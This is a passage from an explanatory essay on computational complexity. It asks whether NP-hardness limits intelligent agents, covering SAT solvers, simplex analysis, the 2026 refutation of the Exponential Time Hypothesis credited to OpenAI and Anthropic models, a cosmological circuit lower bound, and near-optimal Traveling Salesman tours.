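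Solvers also prefer to guess variables involved in recent conflicts, delete learned clauses that prove to be of little use, and occasionally restart the search with the remaining clauses. If a conflict arises when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution.

Planners can also use SAT solvers. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. In its general form it is PSPACE-complete, partly because the shortest plan may be exponentially long. SatPlan, a 1992 program, fixed the number of steps in advance. It used one variable for each fact and each action at each step, and clauses encoding what every action requires and changes. If no plan of ten steps exists, the planner tries eleven. These formulas, and those engineers use to look for errors in chips and software, can have millions of variables, but solvers often finish them in minutes.

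### Competition results

Researchers measure progress at the annual SAT Competition. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the main track uses 300 to 600 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. Solvers must provide a certificate for every answer, whether yes or no, so a program can check the answer.

The winner of the main track in 2026 solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by the research group SAtRes. The group's own solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas on 32 processor cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds. Five times as much processor time per formula let it solve only one more, so a little extra hardware would not be enough to solve the remaining formulas.

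These scores don't estimate the share of practical formulas that solvers can handle, because the organisers want formulas that separate good solvers from better ones. The 2026 SAT Competition rules require each main-track team to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten must take the older solver MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own program within an hour. A related contest uses constraints written as inequalities over true-or-false variables. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* explains that its organisers limited the number of easy instances after entrants solved many of the previous year's instances very quickly.

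Specialists' experience outside competitions is similar. Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee tells his boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can all these famous people. The cartoon implied that people should give up once a problem was shown to be NP-complete. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow writes that NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches, because good tools exist for many practical instances. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he went further and told a student's uncle that people who don't go looking for hard problems will rarely meet one they can't solve.

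Some of this success comes from selection, because engineers who get stuck on a formula rewrite it or drop the project, and nobody counts the formulas they abandoned. But neither selection nor the new worst-case algorithms can explain how a program can solve any formula with a million variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat CDCL in practice.

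### Why solvers succeed, and where they fail

The usual explanation is that formulas from industry have structure that a solver can exploit. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman made one version of this explanation precise by defining a backdoor, a set of variables whose values, once chosen well, let a simple procedure such as propagation solve the rest of the formula. In a logistics planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables, they found a backdoor of only 12. Those 12 variables have 4,096 combinations of values, so a solver that branched on them first could ignore most of the search space.

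A small backdoor explains why a short route to the answer exists, but not how solvers find it. The input doesn't identify the twelve variables to try, and finding a smallest backdoor is itself a hard problem. Researchers have proposed other measures, such as how cleanly a formula divides into loosely connected clusters, but none of them reliably predicts how long a solver will take on a new industrial formula.

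The failures of CDCL solvers are better understood than their successes. Every clause a CDCL solver learns follows by repeated use of one rule, resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not-x". When the solver finds that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses amount to a proof by resolution, so it must be slow on any unsolvable formula whose resolution proofs are all long.

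The pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't occupy n holes with one pigeon to a hole, gives small formulas with this property. The formula for the opposite claim has a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, a clause for each pigeon that puts it in some hole, and a clause for each hole and pair of pigeons that keeps the two from sharing it. With 20 holes there are 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. A child can see by counting that the claim is false. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with n, and plain CDCL has no realistic chance of finishing even at 20 holes.

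The solver fails because it doesn't detect that the pigeons are interchangeable, so it repeatedly rules out the same arrangement under different names. A preprocessing step called symmetry breaking removes the difficulty by adding clauses that put the pigeons in a fixed order. The main-track winner in 2026 and Mallob both used a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma. The difficulty also depends on the method for contradictory sets of statements about odd and even sums. These can require exponentially long resolution proofs, but the method schools teach for simultaneous equations exposes the contradiction quickly.

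Random formulas are a more serious obstacle. A 3-SAT formula with randomly chosen clauses is usually easy to satisfy when it has few clauses per variable. At about 4.27 clauses per variable, the chance that a solution exists drops sharply from near one to near zero, and formulas around that point can be too hard for CDCL to solve even with only several hundred variables. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that when the number of clauses per variable is fixed and large enough, almost all random formulas have no solution and need exponentially long resolution proofs. The typical input here is hard for this kind of solver, and no one has found a technique like symmetry breaking that makes these formulas easy. Premise 2 may therefore be true of random 3-SAT even though it is false of many planning formulas a thousand times as large.

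### Training a network with three units

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's well-known theorem about neural networks is just as easy to misread. It concerns a network of three threshold units, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Two units read the input, a string of n zeros and ones, and the third combines their outputs. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a list of inputs labelled 0 or 1, whether any weights and thresholds make the network label all of them correctly. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, argue that results of this kind help to explain why early AI research stalled, but note that the theorem covers only the worst case.

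Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. Their task is easier than the one in the theorem because their data come from the world, rather than from a construction that encodes an NP-complete problem in the labels, and because they can use as many units as they like.

The second advantage matters more than one might expect. Suppose the network may have one hidden unit for every example labelled 1. Each hidden unit has a weight of +1 wherever its example has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0. Its threshold is 0.5 below the number of 1s in the example, so it fires on that example and no other input. The output unit fires whenever any hidden unit does. If no input appears with both labels, this network labels every example correctly, and a program can construct it in one pass through the data.

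A network built this way has only memorised its examples, so the construction doesn't explain why trained networks do well on new data. It does show that the difficulty in the theorem depends on allowing just three units. Blum and Rivest similarly gave an example in which training is hard for one network but easier with a more powerful representation, and they stressed the importance of choosing a suitable network for the task.

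### The simplex method

Theorists can prove part of the explanation for why the simplex method is faster in practice than in the worst case. The method solves linear programs, which ask for the largest value of some quantity, such as profit, subject to limits expressed as linear inequalities. The inequalities define a many-dimensional solid called a polytope. If there is a best value, some corner of the polytope attains it. The method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until it can't improve. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube in d dimensions on which Dantzig's rule for choosing edges visits all 2^d corners, but on industrial problems the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of inequalities.

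Other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the bad case here belongs to one method and not to the problem. But the gap between theory and use is the same kind of gap as with SAT, and Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a way to analyse it in 2001. In their smoothed analysis, an opponent picks the worst input x of a given size, and chance then adds a little noise to every number in it. The smoothed cost is

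max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where T is the number of steps, g is a list of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, σ sets the amount of noise, and E is the average over the noise. If σ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. If σ is very large, the noise swamps the opponent's choice and the result is an average case. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method the smoothed cost is polynomial in the size of the program and 1/σ. Klee and Minty's cube is bad only because its numbers are exactly right, and a slight disturbance spoils it.

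This explanation works well for data that contain measurement errors. It is weaker for programs in which most of the numbers are exactly zero, as is common in industry, because the noise would change the zeros too. It doesn't carry over directly to SAT, since a formula has no numerical values to perturb slightly.

The worst case is worse than Klee and Minty's example showed. Their cube makes one rule for choosing edges take a long path, but short paths exist. A cube in d dimensions has 2d faces, and d moves are enough to get from any corner to any other. Warren Hirsch asked in the 1950s whether n − d moves are always enough on a polytope with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample that needs about 5% more. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that some polynomial in n and d would still be enough. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*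 (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. For any polynomial in n and d, some polytope has two corners whose shortest connecting path is longer than the polynomial allows. No rule for choosing edges can therefore make the simplex method polynomial if it must move from exact corner to exact corner, because even the shortest path can be too long.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture did not slow down any existing software. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* gives an AI system's estimate of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest polytope in the construction. Simplex programs used in practice also don't follow a polytope's edges exactly. Among other tricks, they shift the problem's bounds slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. The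 disproof therefore shows that this trick, which programmers adopted because it worked, gives a real advantage over every method that follows the edges exactly.

### Inputs that an opponent chooses

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for satisfiability fails on some formulas. An opponent who wanted the program to fail could search for those formulas, whereas inputs from a natural process such as the weather aren't chosen to cause trouble.

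In 2007, Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed how to use a fast program that looks for satisfying assignments to find formulas on which it fails. For a program A, their method starts with the statement "some formula of length n is satisfiable, but A finds no solution to it". If the statement is true, the formula and its solution form a short proof, which anyone can check by running A. Cook's method can therefore turn the statement into a 3-SAT formula F that is satisfiable if the statement is true. The next step is to run A on F. If A solves F, the solution contains a formula on which A fails. If A doesn't solve F, then F is itself such a formula. Assuming P ≠ NP, this works for infinitely many values of n.

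The attacker needs A's code, and needs more computing time than A does because F has to describe a complete run of A. The result may also be hard only for A. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the hard distribution may depend on the algorithm, so this theorem does not supply a single source of formulas that is hard for every fast program. If an agent switches to another method or allows itself more time, the attacker has to start again.

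Random choices can also protect an agent from worst-case inputs. In 1999 Douglas McIlroy published a program that makes typical versions of Quicksort take quadratic time. It makes up the list during the sort, giving the least helpful answer to each comparison. But if Quicksort randomly picks the item it compares the others against, the expected number of comparisons is at most about 1.39 n log₂ n for any list of n items prepared in advance.

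An agent has to worry about worst cases when someone who profits from its failure can predict its methods and choose the problems it must solve. Servers on the open internet are in this position, and attackers do send them inputs designed to slow them down. Codebreakers are in a worse position, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard for everybody on nearly every key. A shipping company planning its routes faces neither threat, since its customers don't choose their addresses to make the routes hard to find. A chess player is somewhere in between, because the opponent can steer the game towards complicated positions, but only by legal moves, and has to play those positions too.

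## Asymptotic growth and problems of fixed size

Even if an agent does meet the worst inputs of every size, NP-hardness doesn't determine how long any of them takes to solve, because it concerns growth as inputs get larger without limit. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument about intelligence, that agents can solve only small instances of hard problems and that a far stronger agent can solve only slightly larger ones, concern particular sizes. Deriving them from growth requires further information. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an unusually clear example of this gap.

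### Constants and tables

Theorists describe growth with O-notation. A running time T(n) is O(g(n)) if, for some fixed numbers C and N, T(n) ≤ C × g(n) for every n ≥ N. Theorists leave out the values of C and N because C depends on the machine and the programming language, and a theorem without it covers all ordinary computers. But since C and N can be arbitrarily large, such a theorem doesn't determine the running time at any given size.

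An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 10^100 × n steps would run in linear time and prove that P equals NP. Yet trying every assignment would be faster on every formula with up to 340 variables, and at that size nobody could finish either computation. Conversely, an algorithm that takes 1.000001^n steps runs in exponential time, but it needs fewer than three steps for a million variables.

Real algorithms can have constants nearly as bad. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in O(n log n) steps, a goal theorists had pursued for decades. But their proof applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan call such methods galactic algorithms because nobody would use them on Earth.

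Knowing the exact exponent doesn't determine the constant factor. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4. The proof settles a question from the late 1960s, but it doesn't establish which method is fastest for tables with a thousand rows.

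Sometimes the change in the exponent is tiny. The problem 3SUM asks whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. A well-known method takes about n² steps, and most theorists believed that no algorithm could have a smaller exponent. Anthropic found one that takes n^1.9992 steps, as Bill Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). If the two methods had equal constant factors, the new one would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers.

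Stored answers are a second reason why asymptotic growth doesn't determine the running time at any particular size. A program can hold a table of answers to any finite set of formulas, so a theorem about growth can't rule out fast answers for all formulas up to a chosen size, however large. Such a theorem also doesn't apply to a problem with finitely many inputs, such as chess on the ordinary board.

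Most of these tables are too large to build. With ten variables, there are 960 possible clauses that each use three different variables. Any set of those clauses is a formula, so a table would have to cover 2^960 formulas, or about 10^289. The definition of polynomial time does not count the space needed to store a table in the program, so a useful theorem about a fixed size must limit the program's size as well as its running time.

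### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT could have an algorithm whose running time barely exceeds every polynomial. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) because P ≠ NP was therefore too weak an assumption for many purposes. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

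The strong form, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has at most k literals. It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If it is true, algorithms cannot reduce the exponent of exhaustive search by the same fixed fraction for every k. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

Even if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true, it does not determine how long any particular formula takes to solve. The constant c in its lower bound of 2^(cn) steps for n variables could be one billionth, and the bound for a formula with a billion variables would then be only 2 steps.

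OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. A second refutation appeared the next day in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which credits the discovery to an internal research version of the company's model Claude. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. For every fixed k, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT in

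2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows. Whatever constant c one picks, the exponent is therefore smaller than cn for all large enough n, and this contradicts ETH.

Both companies published proofs that the proof checker Lean had verified, although OpenAI's Lean version has a slightly weaker bound. Simpler arguments soon followed. Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's proof. O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali both aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. A month later, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) pointed to an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

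### How the algorithm counts solutions

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain the one in its main text using a formula with two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula: the four in which y is true, and the one in which y is false while x and z are true. Because the clauses share y, a program can't count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply the results, as it could if they had no variable in common.

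The algorithm first turns counting into arithmetic, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) equals 1 when "x or y" holds and 0 otherwise, and the second clause has a similar expression. Multiplying the two expressions and adding the products over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions.

Now the algorithm replaces y, in the second clause only, with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number it can vary. The total becomes 5 − 2T, a straight line with slope −2. At T = 0 the blend is y, so the total is the true count. At T = 1 the blend is z, and the second clause becomes "z or z", which shares no variables with the first. There are three ways to satisfy "x or y" and one way to satisfy "z or z", so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. A program given the total and the slope at T = 1 can therefore follow the line back to T = 0 and get 5, without counting the solutions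 of the original formula directly.

Hard formulas are not so easy to split into independent parts. The algorithm divides the variables into groups, but clauses in one group still depend on totals from the others, such as how many of a group's variables are true. It has to go through every combination of these totals. It also needs the slope of the curve, the rate at which the slope changes, and further such rates, which take a lot of computation. Making the groups smaller increases the number of totals, and using fewer totals means computing more rates of change. OpenAI's proof balances the group size, the number of totals and the number of rates so that each group's share of the variables shrinks as the formula grows.

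The share shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, the number of groups grows as √(log n) / (log log n)². With natural logarithms, this expression is below 1 for every n from 100 to about 10^2390, and the algorithm does not divide the formula at all unless there are at least two groups.

The method also differs from the SAT solvers that engineers use, which depend on the structure of the formula. Dias and Lima prove that one form of the method needs more than polynomial time even on a simple chain of clauses, though an ordinary program can count that chain's solutions in linear time.

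### Where the improvement begins

OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant hidden in its bound, so Dias and Lima tried several values. If the constant is 2, the bound beats exhaustive search only for formulas with more than about 10^32 variables. The threshold rises to 10^126 if the constant is 3, and to 10^3517 if it is 10. Schöning's 1999 method is faster than exhaustive search, taking about (4/3)^n steps for n variables, and even with a constant of 1 the new bound would not beat it until n reached roughly 10^62.

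In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated thresholds from the settings in the paper. Below 2^(10^10) variables, the main algorithm tries every assignment. A second algorithm, in an appendix, achieves the better bound displayed above, but it is also an exhaustive search until the variables and clauses together number more than 2^131071, which has 39,457 digits. Nobody could write down a formula that large, since the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms.

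The odd-looking exponent comes from a rounding step. The appendix algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of the input's size, rounds it up, divides by 131,072 and rounds down to a whole number. The result determines how much of the shortcut the algorithm uses. Until the logarithm exceeds 131,071, the result is zero and the algorithm sums over all assignments. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no time savings over exhaustive search until the logarithm exceeds a billion.

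Anthropic's algorithm is also impractical. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that the published version overtakes the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT formulas at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Improvements lower the estimate to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). Majdoddin also gives a reason to think further tuning won't be enough. In a model that keeps only the main term of the running time, no algorithm with the same grid-like construction can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables. Both laboratories state in their papers that their algorithms are not for practical use.

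The refutation changed what theorists know about growth, but the new algorithms did not make any formula easier for anyone to solve. Arguments that used ETH to support a limit on intelligence lost a premise in October 2026, but inferring that machines had become more powerful because ETH was false would be just as mistaken as inferring a limit from ETH. Mathematicians may yet find practical methods by studying the proofs, though the bound itself is no evidence that such methods exist.

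### What the refutation leaves untouched

The result covers only some NP-complete problems, even as a statement about growth. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, or for the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and 2^n for Traveling Salesman. Both problems reduce to 3-SAT, but the reduction adds so many variables that it cancels the gain.

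A small increase is enough to do this. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems that ask for a connected set of points in a network. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses about n log n variables for a network of n points. Substituting n log n for n in the new bound gives an exponent that grows roughly as n √(log n) log log n, which is faster than n. Solving the problem by translating it into 3-SAT would therefore be slower than trying every set of points. The improvement does carry over to problems without such a condition, such as finding a large set of points with no links between them.

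Most of the lower bounds derived from ETH also survive in a weaker form. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a more cautious conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It holds that for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves all formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps. The new algorithms are consistent with it because their exponent, though smaller than n, eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other power of n below 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive many of the old results from this conjecture with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm could find a tour through all n points of a flat network in 2^(o(√n)) steps, where o(√n) means anything that grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49) steps. A variant of SETH that allows clauses of any length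 also remains open.

P versus NP also remains open. A polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent that grows only like log n, and the new exponent is much closer to n than to log n. Fortnow adds that even subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, where the power of n shrinks towards zero, and the new algorithms are much slower than that.

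### What a million times more computing adds

Defenders of the argument can reply that these examples are very unusual. Most algorithms in daily use have modest constants, and exponential growth can make a problem intractable at quite small sizes. Exhaustive search, for instance, has a small constant but is infeasible for a formula with a hundred variables.

Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose an algorithm takes C × b^n steps. Multiplying the step budget by F adds log F / log b to the largest n the algorithm can handle, whatever the value of C. If the algorithm takes C × n^k steps instead, the same increase multiplies the largest n by F^(1/k). The table below sets C to 1 and compares a budget of 10^14 steps, a little over a day's work at a billion steps a second, with a budget a million times larger.

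| Steps needed | Largest n with 10^14 steps | Largest n with 10^20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n! | 16 | 21 |
| 2^n | 46 | 66 |
| 1.307^n | 120 | 172 |
| 2^(√n) | 2,162 | 4,414 |
| n³ | 46,415 | 4,641,588 |

The first row is the growth rate for trying every order of visiting n cities, and the second is for exhaustive search on a 3-SAT formula. The third, 1.307^n, is for a randomised 3-SAT method called PPSZ, after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It is close to the best proven bound for formulas small enough for anyone to run a program on. The 20 extra variables at 2^n and the hundredfold gain at n³ were already given for premise 3. With PPSZ, the same increase in computing adds 52 variables. Some NP-hard problems on flat maps have the kind of growth shown in the fourth row, and for them the largest size roughly doubles.

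As with Schöning's method, the better algorithm raises the limit more than the extra hardware does. On the smaller budget, PPSZ raises it from 46 variables to 120. Exhaustive search would need about 2 × 10^22 times as much computing to reach 120.

Physics severely limits an agent that gains only computing power. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have carried out at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. With that many operations, exhaustive search could handle formulas with 398 variables, and an algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps could handle 1,032. Engineers routinely work with formulas a thousand times as large. If those formulas all took as long as the proven worst-case bounds allow, no increase in computing power could help, and premise 3 would be true of them.

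The figure 1.307^n is an upper bound on the running time of PPSZ, which finishes within that time with high probability. It does not show that any formula with 1,032 variables takes that long to solve, by PPSZ or any other method. Showing that a particular size is out of reach requires a lower bound with explicit constants.

### A proven limit at a fixed size

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved a lower bound of this kind, which first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis. They published an improved version in 2002 as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic*. The problem is to decide whether sentences in a formal language called WS1S are true. The sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them, and can use "and", "or", "not", "for every", "there exists" and the idea of the next number. One true example is "every nonempty finite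 set of numbers has a largest member". A program can in principle decide every sentence in WS1S.

Stockmeyer and Meyer considered circuits of two-input gates that take a sentence encoded as bits and output 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They proved that any such circuit that is correct for every sentence of up to 610 symbols, a length that fits easily on one page, must contain more than 10^125 gates. The bound has no hidden constant and depends on no unproven assumption.

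The proof starts by counting functions and circuits. A function that takes n bits and returns one bit has a table of 2^n outputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Describing a circuit with s gates takes roughly s log₂ s bits, because the description has to include where each gate gets its inputs. When s is much smaller than 2^n / n, there are fewer circuits than functions, so some functions have no circuit that small. For n = 430, 2^n / n is more than 10^126.

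Counting shows that very hard functions exist but doesn't identify one. A short formula in the logic can, because the logic's sets can encode entire tables and circuits. The formula describes "the first function, in a fixed order, that no circuit with this many gates computes". For each input x, there is then a sentence that is true exactly when that function returns 1 on x. Stockmeyer and Meyer kept these sentences within 610 symbols. A circuit that decided all such sentences could compute the hard function if the fixed part of the sentence were wired in and only x varied. It must therefore have at least as many gates as the hard function requires.

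The bound also applies to a stored table, because a table is a circuit and storing its entries requires gates. Reusing a small amount of hardware for a long time doesn't avoid the bound either, because running a device for T steps is equivalent to connecting T copies of it in a row, each passing its state to the next. A machine with 10^50 gates, including its memory and everything stored there, would have to run for more than 10^75 steps on some sentence. This applies to brains and superintelligent machines as long as circuits of comparable size can simulate them. For this particular task and input size, complexity theory shows that no agent of physically realistic size can succeed every time.

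The guarantee still covers only the worst case. A much smaller circuit might correctly decide nearly all sentences of 610 symbols, and the sentences in the proof describe functions that nobody has a practical reason to compute. Engineers have used a program called MONA, which decides sentences in this language, to check hardware and software designs, and it often finishes quickly on the sentences that arise in that work.

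For 3-SAT, a comparable theorem might state that every circuit for formulas with a thousand variables needs at least 10^30 gates, but nobody has proved anything like it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) notes that circuit bounds are a natural route to bounds on running time, since a standard simulation turns T steps of a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, into a circuit with O(T log T) gates. But it considers unconditional bounds for general computers far beyond current techniques, so researchers prove bounds for restricted kinds of circuit instead. Aaronson wrote in late November that a proof of P ≠ NP no longer seemed far off, but such a proof would not have to include a bound for any particular size. Without such a bound, the evidence that formulas of a given size are intractable is that known methods fail to solve them.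 Cryptographers rely on the same sort of evidence when they choose key sizes.

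## Exact optimality and good-enough answers

Premise 2, that agents can solve hard problems only at small sizes, also assumes that an agent needs an exact answer. It may need only an answer that is provably close to the best, or one that serves its purpose, and finding such an answer can take far less computing time. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, whose software finds short tours, received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* recounts that within an hour he had a round trip only 0.09% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference of under four hours on a walk of 178 days. He found the shortest trip the next day, but a team needed until March 2025 and about 44 years of processor time to prove that nothing shorter exists.

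Theorists use an approximation ratio to measure how close an algorithm's answers are to the best possible. An algorithm for finding a shortest tour has ratio 2 if, on every input, its tour is at most twice as long as the shortest. For a maximisation problem, a ratio of 0.9 means the algorithm achieves at least 90% of the maximum on every input. Helsgaun's program has no useful guarantee of this kind. The team established how good the tour was after the program had found it, and only for that one set of bars.

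### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a planning problem that AI researchers have used as a test since about 1970. Blocks stand in towers on a table, and the task is to turn one given arrangement into another. Each move takes the top block off a tower and puts it on another tower or on the table, which has room for every block. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in the early 1990s that finding a plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard.

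A simple method never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves. A block is settled if it and everything below it already stand as the goal requires, and misplaced otherwise. The method puts every misplaced block on the table and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Settled blocks can stay where they are, because none of them sits above a misplaced block. Each misplaced block moves at most twice, so a plan for m misplaced blocks has at most 2m moves.

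No plan can have fewer than m moves. Suppose that a plan never moves a certain block. The block underneath can't move either, since only a block with nothing on it can move, and the same goes for every block down to the table. That part of the tower is therefore the same at the end as at the start. Since the plan reaches the goal, the block was settled all along. So every misplaced block moves at least once, and the minimum lies between m and 2m. (Taking down every tower, settled blocks included, would lose the guarantee. With one block out of place among a hundred, it could take nearly two hundred moves instead of one or two.)

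Deciding which blocks need two moves is the hard part. Suppose A stands on B and C stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A can't go to D until C leaves, and C can't go to B until A leaves. One of them has to wait on the table to break this deadlock, so the minimum is three moves, while the simple method takes four. With a hundred such pairs in a ring, moving one block to the table frees all the others, so the minimum is 101 moves, while the simple method takes 200. In larger problems a block can belong to many deadlocks at once, and choosing the fewest blocks that break all of them is NP-hard. A robot that only has to build the towers doesn't need to find the fewest.

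### Records for the Traveling Salesman problem

A laptop that checked every possible tour would need roughly 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, a figure that the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes from a newspaper. The record-setting programs don't check every tour. One program looks for short tours, and another computes a length that no tour can beat.

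A crude version of the second computation adds up the two shortest roads at every city and halves the total. No tour can be shorter than this, because every tour uses two roads at each city. Concorde, the exact solver behind most of the records, gets a better bound from a linear program. The program gives each road a fraction between 0 and 1, requires the fractions at each city to add up to two, and minimizes the total length, with each road's length multiplied by its fraction. The result may be several separate loops, so Concorde adds rules that the fractions on the roads connecting any group of cities to the rest must add up to at least two. Every tour obeys these rules, so the minimum is no longer than the shortest tour. If there is still a gap between this bound and the best tour found, Concorde adds further rules or splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a particular road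 and tours that don't.

Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) report in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* that solving the problem exactly for the points of a chip design took more than 136 years of processor time. They also published a certificate that another program could check in about 569 hours. Here too, Helsgaun's heuristic had already found an optimal tour, and the long computation confirmed that no shorter one exists.

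For larger inputs, researchers have found tours and proved a limit on how much longer they can be than the shortest possible tour. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* gives the figures for stars.

| Stops on the tour | Proven limit on excess length |
|---|---|
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 0 |
| 85,900 points of a chip design | 0 |
| 119,614 stars | 0 |
| 1,904,711 places around the world | 0.0471% |
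| 2,079,471 stars | 0.00074% |
| 1,331,906,450 stars | 0.38% |

The University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) reports a tour that is at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. On a drive from New York to Los Angeles, the same proportional excess would be at most half a city block.

Yuichi Nagata found the shortest known world tour in October 2025, cutting 44 metres from a tour of about 7.5 million kilometres. The best tour known in 2007 was within about 0.067% of the optimum, and Helsgaun reached 0.0474% in October 2011, according to the lengths and dates in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. *Complexity no Bar to AI* dates the 0.0474% figure to 2007, but only the lower bound is that old. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap exists because the tour is too long and how much because the bound is too low.

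Finding an exact optimum can take a long time even when the lower bound is already very tight. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed sets of points in the plane on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially, even though the linear program's lower bound is extremely close to the length of the shortest tour.

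### Why tours in the plane are easy to approximate

Finding the shortest tour of cities on a flat map with straight-line distances is NP-hard. But in 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found a polynomial-time approximation scheme for this problem, which means that for every ε above zero, there is a polynomial-time algorithm whose tour is guaranteed to be at most 1 + ε times as long as the shortest.

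Arora's algorithm encloses the map in a square, divides it into four smaller squares, and keeps dividing until each square holds at most one city. It searches only tours that cross the side of a square at one of m evenly spaced points, called portals, and cross each side only a few times. For each small square and each pattern of entrances and exits, it computes the shortest way to visit the cities inside. It then combines the results for four neighbouring squares into results for the larger square that contains them, repeating this until it has covered the map. Because there are few portals and few crossings, the number of patterns stays manageable.

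Going through portals lengthens a tour only slightly. With the side of the smallest squares as the unit of length, portals on a side of length s are s/m apart, so using one adds a detour of at most about s/m. The algorithm first shifts the grid by a random amount, which gives any grid line about a 1/s chance of carrying sides of length s. The expected detour from sides of that length is therefore about s/m × 1/s = 1/m for each crossing. There are roughly log n different lengths, so the total is about (log n)/m, which is ε when m = (log n)/ε. The number of grid lines a tour crosses is roughly proportional to its length, so the tour grows by a fraction proportional to ε. A similar calculation justifies the limit on crossings.

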